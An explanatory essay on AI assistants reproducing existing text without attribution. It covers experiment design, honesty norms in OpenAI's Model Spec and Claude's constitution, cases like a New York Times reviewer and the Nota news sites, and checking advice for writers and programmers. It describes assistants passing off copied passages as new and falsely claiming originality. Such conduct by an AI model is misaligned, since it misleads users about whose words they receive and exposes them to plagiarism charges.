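A direct test would start with ordinary requests for tutorials, encyclopedia articles and essays. Researchers could search the answers for existing text, as Aerni and colleagues did, and select copied passages that appear on only a few pages, to exclude stock phrases and standard licences. At the rates in that study, 4,000 answers should provide about 100 matches of 100 characters, but 100 matches of 1,000 characters would require about a million answers. Asking mainly for encyclopedia articles would probably reduce the number of answers needed.

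The experiment would also need passages that are definitely new. A web search can't confirm that a passage is new, so researchers could use an OLMo model and search its whole training corpus. They would match the new passages to the copied ones by subject, length and predictability. Otherwise readers might score well just by marking the most formal or familiar-sounding text as copied.

Participants would read complete answers and highlight any wording they thought had existed before. Some should be ordinary users and others specialists in the subject. They should first read a few answers without any mention of copying, and say how they would use and credit the text. Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest that people notice much more once they know what to look for, and nobody warns the user of an assistant before each answer. Letting a separate group use a search engine would show how much of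 the difficulty comes from failing to suspect a passage and how much from failing to find its source.

Counting only the copies that people caught would be misleading, because a reader who highlighted everything would catch them all. This could be a real problem. In an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults, described in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database. Someone who believes this might expect every sentence to exist already. Psychologists deal with such differences by using a measure of sensitivity:

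sensitivity = z(share of copied passages marked) − z(share of new passages marked)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with 50% at zero. If a reader marks 60% of the copied passages and 55% of the new ones, the sensitivity is 0.25 − 0.13, or about 0.1, which is barely better than guessing. If another reader also marks 60% of the copied passages but only 10% of the new ones, the sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, so this reader is much better at telling copied passages from new ones.

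The researchers could then have participants write short essays using the answers. A week later, participants would say whether the wording of each passage was their own, the assistant's or someone else's. Comparing their replies with the search results would show how often people forget that they used the assistant, and how often they remember using it but don't know that it was copying.

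## What honesty about sources asks of an assistant

Someone who mistakes an assistant's copied paragraph for new writing has formed a false belief by using the assistant. It is harder to decide whether the assistant misled them, because every statement in the answer may be true. For example, the assistant might reproduce someone else's tutorial that is correct in every line.

### What a request to "write" implies

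If you ask a colleague to write a paragraph and it has no quotation marks, you will normally assume that they composed it, even if they don't say so, because quotation marks are the usual way to signal borrowed words. Assistants use quotation marks too, so their users have some reason to assume the same about text without them.

Users may then act on that belief. Aerni and colleagues point out that people who mistake copied fragments for new text may face "unintended consequences" if they redistribute them. A student might hand the paragraph in, or a novelist might promise a publisher that every sentence is original. Both would probably have acted differently if they had known, which seems a good test of whether it matters that the assistant didn't tell them. The person who asked for an Nginx tutorial would probably have used the standard configuration file anyway.

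One objection is that an assistant that returns a paragraph hasn't claimed that the wording is original. "Write" doesn't always mean "write something new", and someone who says "write me a standard tenancy agreement" wants standard wording. The many people who think that an assistant looks up its answers in a database may not expect new wording at all. The objection is fair where users want standard text, but it is less convincing for a personal essay or a poem, where they usually want something new.

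Nobody needs to credit common phrases, because they have no owner. This limits how much text an assistant should mark, but it should still mark a distinctive paragraph it has memorized.

The more serious objection is that an assistant can't disclose what it doesn't know, and a model working from its weights has no record of where a sentence came from. Its position is fairly similar to that of a freelance writer who remembers sentences very well but not where they read them, with the provider as the writer's agency. If the writer submits a remembered paragraph in good faith, they haven't lied, and their ignorance excuses them for not disclosing it. But once editors have shown them several examples, they can't honestly keep promising original work. An agency that knows about the habit should check the work or warn its clients, even if the writer can't tell which paragraphs are remembered.

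### Three ways to leave someone with a false belief

Lying, in the ordinary sense, means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. Misleading by silence means leaving someone with a false belief when you know enough to correct it and can see that it matters to them. Failing to warn requires only general knowledge, such as a company knowing that its product sometimes copies, even if it doesn't know whether a particular response was copied.

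An assistant may not have beliefs or intentions in the human sense. For practical purposes we can ask what information the system had and whether its answer was consistent with that information. Here is how three invented cases come out:

| Case | Lying? | Misleading by silence? | Failing to warn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cover letter contains "to the best of my understanding" | No | No | No |
| A user asks for a new funeral poem and gets Christina Rossetti's "Remember" without her name | Only if the assistant says it wrote the poem and could have recognised it | Yes, if it could have recognised the poem | Yes, if the user had no warning |
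| A user asks for a paragraph about a lighthouse and gets one from a local history page | Probably not, though a claim that the text is new would be unfounded | Depends on how the system got the text | Yes, if the user had no warning |

The assistant clearly doesn't need to flag the idiom, because the applicant doesn't think the phrase is new, wouldn't change anything after learning that others have used it, and would find a warning silly.

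Rossetti's "Remember" is the clearest case of misleading by silence. The poem is famous, so a current model could probably identify it if asked. The user is about to read it aloud as a poem written for their grandmother, and some of the mourners may recognise it. The harm comes entirely from the user not knowing the source. Rossetti published the poem in 1862, so copyright is not a problem, and the user might have been delighted to choose it knowingly. If they had asked for the poem by name, leaving out Rossetti's name would have misled nobody.

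How we judge the lighthouse paragraph depends on how the system produced it, which the user can't tell from reading it. If the model recalled the text from its weights, the system probably had no usable information about the source, and the fault lies in the missing warning. If software had just fetched the history page, the model had the page in its context and could have put the sentences in quotation marks. If an output filter had matched the text, the provider's software had detected the copying even though the model had not.

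Suppose the user asks whether the text is original, and the assistant replies, "Yes, I wrote it from scratch." If the model recalled the text and can't tell that it did, the assistant has made a confident claim without evidence. This isn't quite a lie, because a lie requires believing the opposite, but an assistant should avoid such claims too, as a careful person does.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

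OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company has reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

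This summary covers the question "Did you copy this?" quite well, since a model that can't tell should say so. It is less clear about the unmarked passage itself because it doesn't mention whose words the model is using, although you could argue that reciting a poem is something the model "does".

Two of the other values, care and human agency, may be more useful here. OpenAI's idea of care includes following relevant social and professional norms and doing work that people can rely on, and putting quotation marks around borrowed text is one of the best-established norms of writing. Its idea of human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and a user can't choose to credit Rossetti without knowing that she wrote the poem. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a passage in which OpenAI wants its models to consider "overlooked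 consequences" and raise them when appropriate, and an accusation of plagiarism would be one such consequence.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an earlier update, in August 2026, added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who writes "since you made this up yourself, I don't need to cite anything" relies on such a premise.

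The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, released in 2024, listed "Respect creators and their rights" among its rules and "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists respect for creators among a later version's platform rules, alongside complying with the law. But a creator's interests and a user's interests can differ. An assistant can protect a living poet by refusing to print a poem, but the refusal tells the user little about whose words appear in other answers. An assistant that recites Rossetti without attribution also misinforms the user, even though the poems are out of copyright.

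In an example from the October 2025 version, now superseded, a user asks to see a piece of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI (2025) approves of an answer that sets the words apart, describes them as an excerpt from a 1930s leaflet and criticises them, noting that the answer "clearly marks the quotation". The main purpose of marking it is to avoid seeming to endorse the propaganda rather than to credit its author, but the example shows that OpenAI expects its models to separate quoted words from their own when they know they are quoting.

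In the same version, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to supply the text they want transformed. The company handles unauthorized content in other ways, such as blocking requests, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge. The same reasoning applies to memorized text, so the company has to act if the model lacks the information. Blocking a passage, however, helps its author more than the reader.

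The authority OpenAI gave a rule about marking copied text would also matter. In the 2025 version, context alone can override a guideline, only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule, and nobody in the conversation can override a root-level rule. Mowshowitz describes this hierarchy as fundamentally unchanged in 2026. Marking quotations would make a sensible guideline, because someone who wants text for a greetings card doesn't need notes about sources. A rule against falsely assuring people that text is original should be harder to override, because a developer selling an essay-writing app would have an obvious reason to override it.

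Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which is described there as a detailed account of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and as playing a crucial role in training. Anthropic says the document discusses the "high standards of honesty" the company wants Claude to hold. Those standards have an exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", which Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, illustrates with playing devil's advocate or another character. So Claude isn't lying when the speaker of a poem it produces claims to be dying. But the exception concerns whether the poem's content is sincere, which is a separate question from who wrote it.

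Neither OpenAI's short definition of honesty nor Anthropic's phrase about high standards mentions unmarked copying, so applying them to it takes interpretation. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's reliance on rules with the constitution's emphasis on character. OpenAI could add a rule that names the case, while Anthropic would hope that Claude, on recognising Rossetti's poem, would mention her, as an honest person would. Neither approach gives a model information about the lighthouse paragraph. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A copied paragraph with no known source would be a good one to include.

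Published rules also describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Duties that are feasible now

An assistant can't have a duty to identify every copied sentence, because no current assistant could do it. Several narrower duties are realistic:

| Duty | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quote and name a source when it is known | A fetched page, or text famous enough for the model to recognise | False source names |
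| Admit uncertainty when asked | Training the model to answer this question accurately | The user still has to search |
| Never guarantee originality | Training, and restraint in advertising | Less reassurance for users |
| Show a match that a filter has found | An index that leads back to sources, and a place to display them | Needless or misleading notices |

The second and third take very little effort, so there seems to be no good reason not to adopt them. A useful reply might be "I can't tell whether this matches existing text. Searching for a distinctive phrase may help."

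Naming sources is riskier, because models often fail to name the right author of a quotation, as Berman and colleagues found. If a developer trained a model to name a source for everything that sounded familiar, users would get many wrong names. A wrong name can be worse than none, because the user stops looking and someone else gets the real writer's credit, as Elon Musk did for OpenAI's launch announcement. It would help if the assistant distinguished a source it has open from one it is recalling. For a recalled source, "This resembles Rossetti's 'Remember'" gives the user something to check without implying that anyone has checked it.

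A Bloom filter holds no text or addresses, so a provider would need to build a second index to point users to the source of a match. GitHub's code references show that this is possible for public code. Many pages may contain the same prose, so an honest notice would say only that the text appears on a page, not that it came from there.

The number of notices would depend on the minimum length of a match. At 30 characters, almost every answer would carry a notice, and people would soon ignore them. At the rates Aerni and colleagues measured in 2024, someone who gets 20 answers a day would see a notice about once every two days with a minimum of 100 characters, and about once every 500 days with a minimum of 1,000. A minimum of a few hundred characters seems a reasonable place to start, with exceptions for licences and other boilerplate.

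A general warning under every answer has the same weakness. About 39 in 40 answers would contain no match of 100 characters, and the warning wouldn't help users identify the ones that do. A warning would probably work better when a user says they are writing an essay or preparing something for publication.

A strict duty could also make assistants worse at quoting. Aerni and colleagues found that models sometimes declined to write a book review because of copyright concerns, although a review doesn't need to reproduce the book. ParaPO, which trains models against copying, also made them worse at quoting on request. If developers respond to criticism by making models refuse or paraphrase more, a grieving family may be unable to get Rossetti's poem even when they ask for it by name. It would be better for them if the assistant provided the poem and marked it as a quotation.

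### Model, provider or user

AI companies have tended to treat copying as something users cause. Aerni and colleagues describe developers dismissing claims of unattributed copying by arguing that deliberate extraction breaks their usage policies and that regurgitation is otherwise rare. They point out that this leaves open who is responsible when a user did nothing to provoke the copying. The person who asked for a funeral poem is one such user, since the request broke no policy.

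A better argument for giving users part of the duty is that only they know what the text is for. The same paragraph may be harmless in private notes and a serious problem in a thesis, and neither the model nor the provider can reliably predict how it will be used. In its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI calls responsible use a "shared priority" and says that its rules are no substitute for professional duties or ethical obligations. That seems right, though incomplete. For example, an editor who publishes a paragraph is responsible for it, however it was produced.

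Users can act only on what they can find out, and for most assistants only the provider can search the training data. Providers also decide how often to repeat text in training, which passages to index and what to show users, so they largely control whether copied text reaches someone unmarked. The duty to warn users, and to show them the matches that filters find, therefore belongs mainly to providers. If another company built the app, it shares that duty. For example, Gemini can supply a source address with a match, and a developer who discards it withholds information the user needs.

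That leaves fairly little for the model to do. It should mark words it takes from a page it has open, name a famous author whose work it recognises, and not claim that text is its own when that is uncertain. Putting more of the duty on the model would be convenient for providers, because having it say "I'm not sure" requires almost nothing of them.

Showing users when an assistant's text matches an existing source could add to its provider's legal costs. Each notice would record that the product had reproduced existing text, and a copyright plaintiff could ask for all of these records. A provider being sued over copied articles may therefore have a legal reason not to disclose the passages its users most need to know about.

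## What students, researchers, journalists and programmers should do

Providers rarely show users which passages match existing text, so anyone who submits, publishes or ships an assistant's output has to check it for copied passages themselves. Under academic and editorial rules, they are generally responsible for any copying they miss. How much they should check depends on what the text is for, and on whether the risk is plagiarism, copyright infringement or breach of a software licence.

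### Plagiarism without infringement, and the reverse

Plagiarism is presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. Copyright infringement is using a protected work without permission, when no legal exception applies. Talisman points out in *How to Plagiarize* that each can happen without the other. A student who hands in Christina Rossetti's "Remember" as their own poem has plagiarised, but the copyright expired long ago, so crediting Rossetti would fix the problem. A blogger who reposts a whole newspaper article under the reporter's name, without permission, hasn't plagiarised but has probably infringed copyright, because giving credit doesn't replace permission.

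In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* (2025), Stanford law professors Lemley and Ouellette argue that people who write with AI seldom infringe copyright but often pass off other people's work as their own, sometimes without knowing it. They think universities and professions, not courts, should continue to handle plagiarism. They distinguish plagiarism and copyright infringement from bad scholarly practice, such as failing to verify a claim or read the relevant literature.

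The black hole passage that Claude 3 Opus reproduced from Wikipedia could cause all three problems. A student who submits it without marking it as a quotation presents other people's sentences as their own. A publisher who prints it without credit also breaks Wikipedia's licence, which allows reuse only with attribution. A student who doesn't check the physics is careless, and would be even if every sentence were new.

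If the student adds a footnote saying "written with the help of ChatGPT", it is honest about the tool but doesn't credit Wikipedia's contributors or help the teacher find the article. *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI* also objects to relying on disclosure because the same statement could cover someone who had AI correct their commas and someone who had it write their whole thesis. Lemley and Ouellette want writers to also make a good-faith effort to find the underlying sources.

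Brian Frye, a law professor at the University of Kentucky, thinks this is unworkable. *Aspirational Attribution*, his reply to the essay, argues that almost everything has been said before, and that an idea produced by an AI model is probably conventional wisdom that nobody owns. He sees little point in requiring writers to search for every phrase, since any reader could do the same. He also says nobody has shown that plagiarism rules lead scholars to produce more work. He would make attribution voluntary.

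Frye's argument is fairly convincing for common ideas and stock phrases, but weak for long copied passages. A thousand characters of someone's prose are not conventional wisdom, and readers are unlikely to search for a source if they don't suspect there is one. Voluntary attribution also requires the writer to know that the passage was copied and whom to credit.

### Who answers for copied text in a research paper

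Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January 2026, ICMJE added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* (ICMJE, 2026). According to that section, AI tools may use material without proper attribution, so the humans involved must cite the right sources, get any permission they need and make sure that no plagiarism has occurred.

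ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* requires people submitting papers to disclose their use of AI. They should also be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in text that the AI produced, and they may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. An author who finds the black hole passage in a draft therefore has to find the Wikipedia article or a better source instead of citing Claude.

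The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, has a similar rule. In its position statement, COPE (2023) holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, including the parts an AI tool produced, and liable for any breach of publication ethics.

"I did not know it was copied" is a poor defence under either rule. COPE makes no exception for ignorance, and an author who says this to an ICMJE journal admits that they had no good basis for asserting that the paper was free of plagiarism. Taken literally, though, the ICMJE rule requires a guarantee that no author using a commercial assistant can give, because nobody outside the company can search the training data. A sensible editor would presumably ask whether the author had made a reasonable effort to check, but neither organisation specifies how much checking is enough.

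Authors still need to disclose their use of AI, even though disclosure doesn't credit anyone. ICMJE warns that not disclosing it may count as misconduct. COPE's updated retraction guidelines also list undisclosed AI involvement as a reason to retract a paper, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

### When a student says "I did not know"

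At many universities, a student who explains that a copied paragraph came from ChatGPT may be admitting to a different offence. The University of Oxford's *Student Disciplinary Procedure (Academic Cases)* (2026), which took effect on September 1, treats unauthorised use of AI in assessed work as misconduct, even if the student has edited the output. Its definition of plagiarism includes AI-generated material as well as other people's writing. At Oxford, the student's explanation is therefore enough for a case against them unless the AI use was authorised.

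If the student had permission to use an assistant, the copied paragraph becomes the main issue. Oxford punishes plagiarism that is intentional or reckless, so a student can be punished without intending to deceive anyone. Under its procedure, a lack of intent is not a reason for a lighter penalty, although deliberate deception can lead to a heavier one.

Much then depends on what counts as reckless. A student who knows that assistants sometimes copy, and submits a page of output without searching for any of it, seems reckless in the ordinary sense. A student who searched for several phrases, found nothing and kept a record has a much better argument that they weren't reckless. If ignorance were a complete defence, students would be safer not checking, which supports Oxford's approach even though it may seem harsh on a student who couldn't have recognised the copy by reading it.

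Oxford also distinguishes plagiarism from poor academic practice, which examiners can handle themselves by deducting up to 10% of the marks. As a guide, the questionable material in such cases should make up no more than 10% of the work. The black hole passage is about 200 words long, which would be about 10% of a 2,000-word essay. Examiners would be more likely to treat the copying as poor practice if it consisted of widely available facts that are hard to paraphrase, and more likely to refer it to the Proctors, the officers who investigate misconduct, if the essay relied heavily on one source.

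One of these criteria fits AI output badly. According to Oxford's guidance, a patchwork of passages from several sources probably indicates poor English or poor understanding rather than intent to deceive. An assistant can produce the same patchwork for a student who writes excellent English, so the pattern now reveals much less about the student.

At the University of Leicester, plagiarism includes using unacknowledged prose, code or graphs from an AI platform, according to Leicester Students' Union's *How to Guide to Misconduct* (2024). The guide also warns students about accidentally failing to acknowledge a source.

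### A book review with another critic's phrases

On January 6, 2026, The New York Times published novelist and journalist Alex Preston's review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. Parts of it closely resembled Christobel Kent's review of the book, which the Guardian had published the previous August. Kent had called the novel's Italy "battered, war-torn, divided, misguided and miraculous", and Preston called it "battered, divided, misguided and miraculous". Both reviews also mentioned circuses on wasteland and described a character as lazy and Machiavellian.

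A reader told the Times about the similarities in late March, nearly three months after publication, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. Preston told the paper that he had used an AI tool on his own draft and had failed to notice the Guardian material before submitting it. The Times added a note linking to Kent's review and said that Preston would no longer write for the paper. He apologized to Kent and the Guardian, according to Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI*.

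The Times accepted in its note that the tool had introduced the material, but still called the use of another writer's work a clear violation of its standards. Preston said he hadn't noticed the material, but he still lost his position. The case also shows that an assistant asked to edit a writer's draft can add someone else's wording.

Neither Preston nor the Times said in their statements where the tool found the review. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* says that the tool went online and took passages from the Guardian. This is likely, because models mostly memorize text that is repeated many times in their training data, and Kent's review was only about five months old. But nobody has published the chat or named the tool, so this is still an inference.

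A search for long exact matches would have missed the sentences that the Guardian compared. The longest string they share is about 35 characters, too short to count as overlap in Aerni and colleagues' study. However, a web search for "misguided and miraculous" might well have found Kent's review, because a short, unusual phrase can stay intact when the sentence around it is lightly reworded.

### Local news rewritten by software

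In another case from spring 2026, the copied text came from articles someone had given the software. Nota, a company that makes AI tools for newsrooms, also ran 11 local news sites. An editor there told Poynter, a journalism institute, that he had put other outlets' local stories through Nota's tools and published the rewritten versions under his own name.

A reporter at Axios's Richmond edition contacted Nota about allegations of stolen content. Nota removed several stories, dismissed the editor, and then took down all 11 sites over two days. *AI local news network shuts down after plagiarism found* (Axios, 2026) reports that Poynter found more than 70 examples of copied material, from at least 29 outlets and 53 journalists. Nota had previously told Axios that its editorial staff wrote and fact-checked every story.

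This case is much closer to ordinary plagiarism than Preston's, because the editor knew which stories he was feeding into the tool. It is not evidence about memorization. But readers of the sites would have had the same difficulty in either case, since the page showed one reporter's byline and no sign of the original.

A third case involves quotations. In September 2026, Science magazine removed an article after discovering that its author had impersonated the freelance journalist Caroline Williams and seemingly used AI to write it. In *AI in journalism*, a list of such incidents for the trade publication Press Gazette, Tobitt (2026) reports that two of the article's quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. Science discovered the impersonation three months after publication, when its staff saw posts by the real Williams warning editors. It isn't known whether an assistant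 supplied the quotations or the impostor copied them.

All three publishers learned of the problem only after publication. Known cases probably over-represent recent journalism, because living authors and attentive readers can recognise it. Paragraphs memorized from an old encyclopedia are less likely to cause a scandal, even if readers encounter them more often.

### Rules about AI don't settle whether text is copied

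Newspapers disagree about how much AI their contributors may use. In August 2026, the Financial Times added a disclaimer to a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because AI had condensed a longer draft and the newspaper's code prohibits using AI in the writing process. Less than two weeks later, according to Tobitt, The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI. Its opinion editor said the test was whether a piece reflected the author's original argument.

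Neither rule would necessarily catch a copied sentence. A columnist could have a sincere and original argument about bond buybacks and still publish a paragraph that the assistant had taken from another columnist. The Financial Times' ban would reduce this risk if contributors followed it, but editors can't tell whether they did by reading a column. Editors who allow AI need a separate rule about wording, such as requiring contributors to identify passages an assistant wrote and search for matching text before submission.

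Editors also need to check whether a quotation is actually text newly written by an AI. Tobitt describes how The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Looking for the original speech or interview would catch both invented quotations and real ones attributed to the wrong person.

### Code that arrives without its licence

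Programmers often reuse one another's code, usually under a licence that sets conditions. The widely used MIT licence lets people include the code in a product they sell, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is stricter: someone who distributes a program containing GPL code must generally make the whole program's source code available on the same terms. If public code has no licence, others can usually reuse it only as far as the law or the hosting site's terms allow.

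Suppose an assistant writes a 40-line function for reading dates, and the function matches one in a GPL project. The project's licence is probably in a separate file or at the top of the original file, so the programmer doesn't see it, but its conditions still apply. If the programmer's company sells the finished program without offering the source code, it goes beyond what the licence permits and may be infringing copyright.

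If the assistant has copied an MIT-licensed function, the programmer can usually fix the problem by adding the missing license notice. A company that wants to keep its source code private would normally have to replace a copied GPL function. The programmer should write the replacement from a description of what the function does, because renaming the variables in the copied version wouldn't make it independent.

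Many code matches are harmless. Copyright may not protect a very short function that has only one sensible form. Longer matches that share comments, unusual names or an arbitrary order of steps deserve more attention.

A programmer who wants to know the licence of suggested code should let GitHub Copilot show matching code instead of blocking it, then read the references it records. They may also need to look for the original project, in case the matching page is a copy with the wrong licence or none.

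Some vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over an AI tool's output and to pay the resulting costs. This promise is called an indemnity, and its conditions vary between products and over time. Before relying on one, a company should check the current contract for at least these points:

- whether it covers the plan the company uses, since personal and free accounts may have no protection
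- whether the company must keep a matching filter on, and whether the filter has to block matches or may simply report them
- whether it still applies after a programmer edits the code or combines it with other code
- whether it excludes output from prompts that asked for existing work.

If a contract provides indemnity only when the filter blocks matching code, a programmer who sets it to show references instead may learn more about the code's source but lose the indemnity. The company should decide which setting to use before programmers choose their own.

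An indemnity also covers only certain legal costs. It doesn't credit the original programmer or help a student accused of plagiarism. A student may be legally allowed to use an MIT-licensed function and still break course rules by submitting it as their own work.

### How much to check

A match of 100 characters or more is unlikely in any one answer, but the risk adds up over a long project. If a student uses 40 answers in a thesis, and the answers are independent, then at Aerni and colleagues' rate of 2.5% the chance that at least one contains such a match is:

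1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64

Some of these matches would be boilerplate, and the rate depends heavily on what the student asks for. But checking a thesis is clearly worthwhile, even if the same check would be excessive for one email.

| Use of the text | Reasonable check |
|---|---|
| Private notes or a routine email | None, but label the assistant's text in any notes that might be reused |
| Coursework or a report for colleagues | Search for a distinctive phrase from each paragraph, and open every linked page |
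| Thesis, research paper, journalism or a book | Do the same with several phrases per paragraph, trace every quotation, and run a plagiarism checker |
| Code in a product | Turn on code references, search for distinctive names and comments, and read the licence for each match |

A writer with limited time should check quotations first, because an error there can harm both the speaker and the real author. The writer should then check explanations of standard topics, such as encyclopedia-style paragraphs and tutorials, because they overlap most with existing text. Anything the assistant wrote after reading web pages should also be checked early, along with any phrase that seems unusually good. Preston's case suggests also checking text about a subject that few people have written about, such as a new novel, because the assistant has few sources to draw on.

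The check itself can be quite simple:

1. **Find out what the assistant read.** Look through the chat for links, uploaded files and signs of a web search. Open those pages first, and search them for phrases from the answer.
2. **Search for short phrases.** Choose four to eight unusual words in a row, put them in quotation marks and search the web. If nothing appears, try another phrase from the same paragraph, since the assistant may have changed a word in the first.
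3. **Compare the surrounding text.** One shared phrase may be a coincidence. If the next sentence also makes the same points in the same order, the passage is probably copied or closely paraphrased.
4. **Look for the earliest version.** Check publication dates and any credit on the page, because the first search result may have copied the text from somewhere else.
5. **Quote it, replace it or remove it.** A writer who wants the wording should put it in quotation marks and cite the source, and get permission if the extract is long enough to need it. Otherwise they should read the source, write their own version and still cite it for any facts or ideas that need credit.

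Asking the assistant to reword the paragraph doesn't solve the problem. Oxford counts paraphrasing without clear acknowledgement as plagiarism, and the new version would be harder to trace to its source.

Different questions also need different tools, and people often choose the wrong one:

| Question | What to use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Has this wording appeared before? | A web search in quotation marks, or a plagiarism checker | Neither covers everything |
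| Did the wording come from the linked page? | A search within that page | The assistant may have taken it from another page |
| Do these words occur in the training data? | OLMoTrace, for Ai2's OLMo models | It doesn't work for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini |
| Does this code match a public project? | GitHub Copilot's code references | Private and very recent code is missing |
| Did this person really say this? | The original recording, transcript or publication | The original may not be public |

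The table omits AI detectors because they don't look for a source. Asking the assistant is useful only if it names a source that the writer can open and compare with the text.

### What to record

A short record helps because people forget which words came from an assistant, and because it can show an examiner or editor that the writer made an effort. It should include the date, the assistant and model, a saved copy of the chat, and whether web search was on. For each passage, the writer should note the phrases they searched for, the tool they used and what they found. One line is enough:

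"Paragraph 4 came from ChatGPT on March 3, with web search off. I searched for two phrases from it in quotation marks and found no match. A plagiarism checker found one match, a book title."

It also helps to keep the assistant's text in a different colour until the final draft. When the assistant's code matches existing code, programmers can put the original's web address and licence in a comment, where the next person to edit the file will see them.

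### What a clean result leaves open

A search that finds nothing makes copying less likely but can't rule it out. Suppose a paragraph has a 10% chance of containing copied text, and the search would find 70% of such copies and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the paragraph contains copied text is:

(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 0.03

These numbers are invented, but they show why an imperfect search is still worthwhile. It cuts the risk by about two-thirds, to roughly one in 30. The copies it misses might come from books that aren't online, paywalled articles, deleted pages or text in another language. Finding no match doesn't show that the ideas are new, the facts are right or a student wrote the paragraph.

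For a personal essay, a poem for a competition or a paper's main argument, even one in 30 may be too high. A writer who needs to promise that the wording is their own should read the sources, close the assistant and write those passages themselves.
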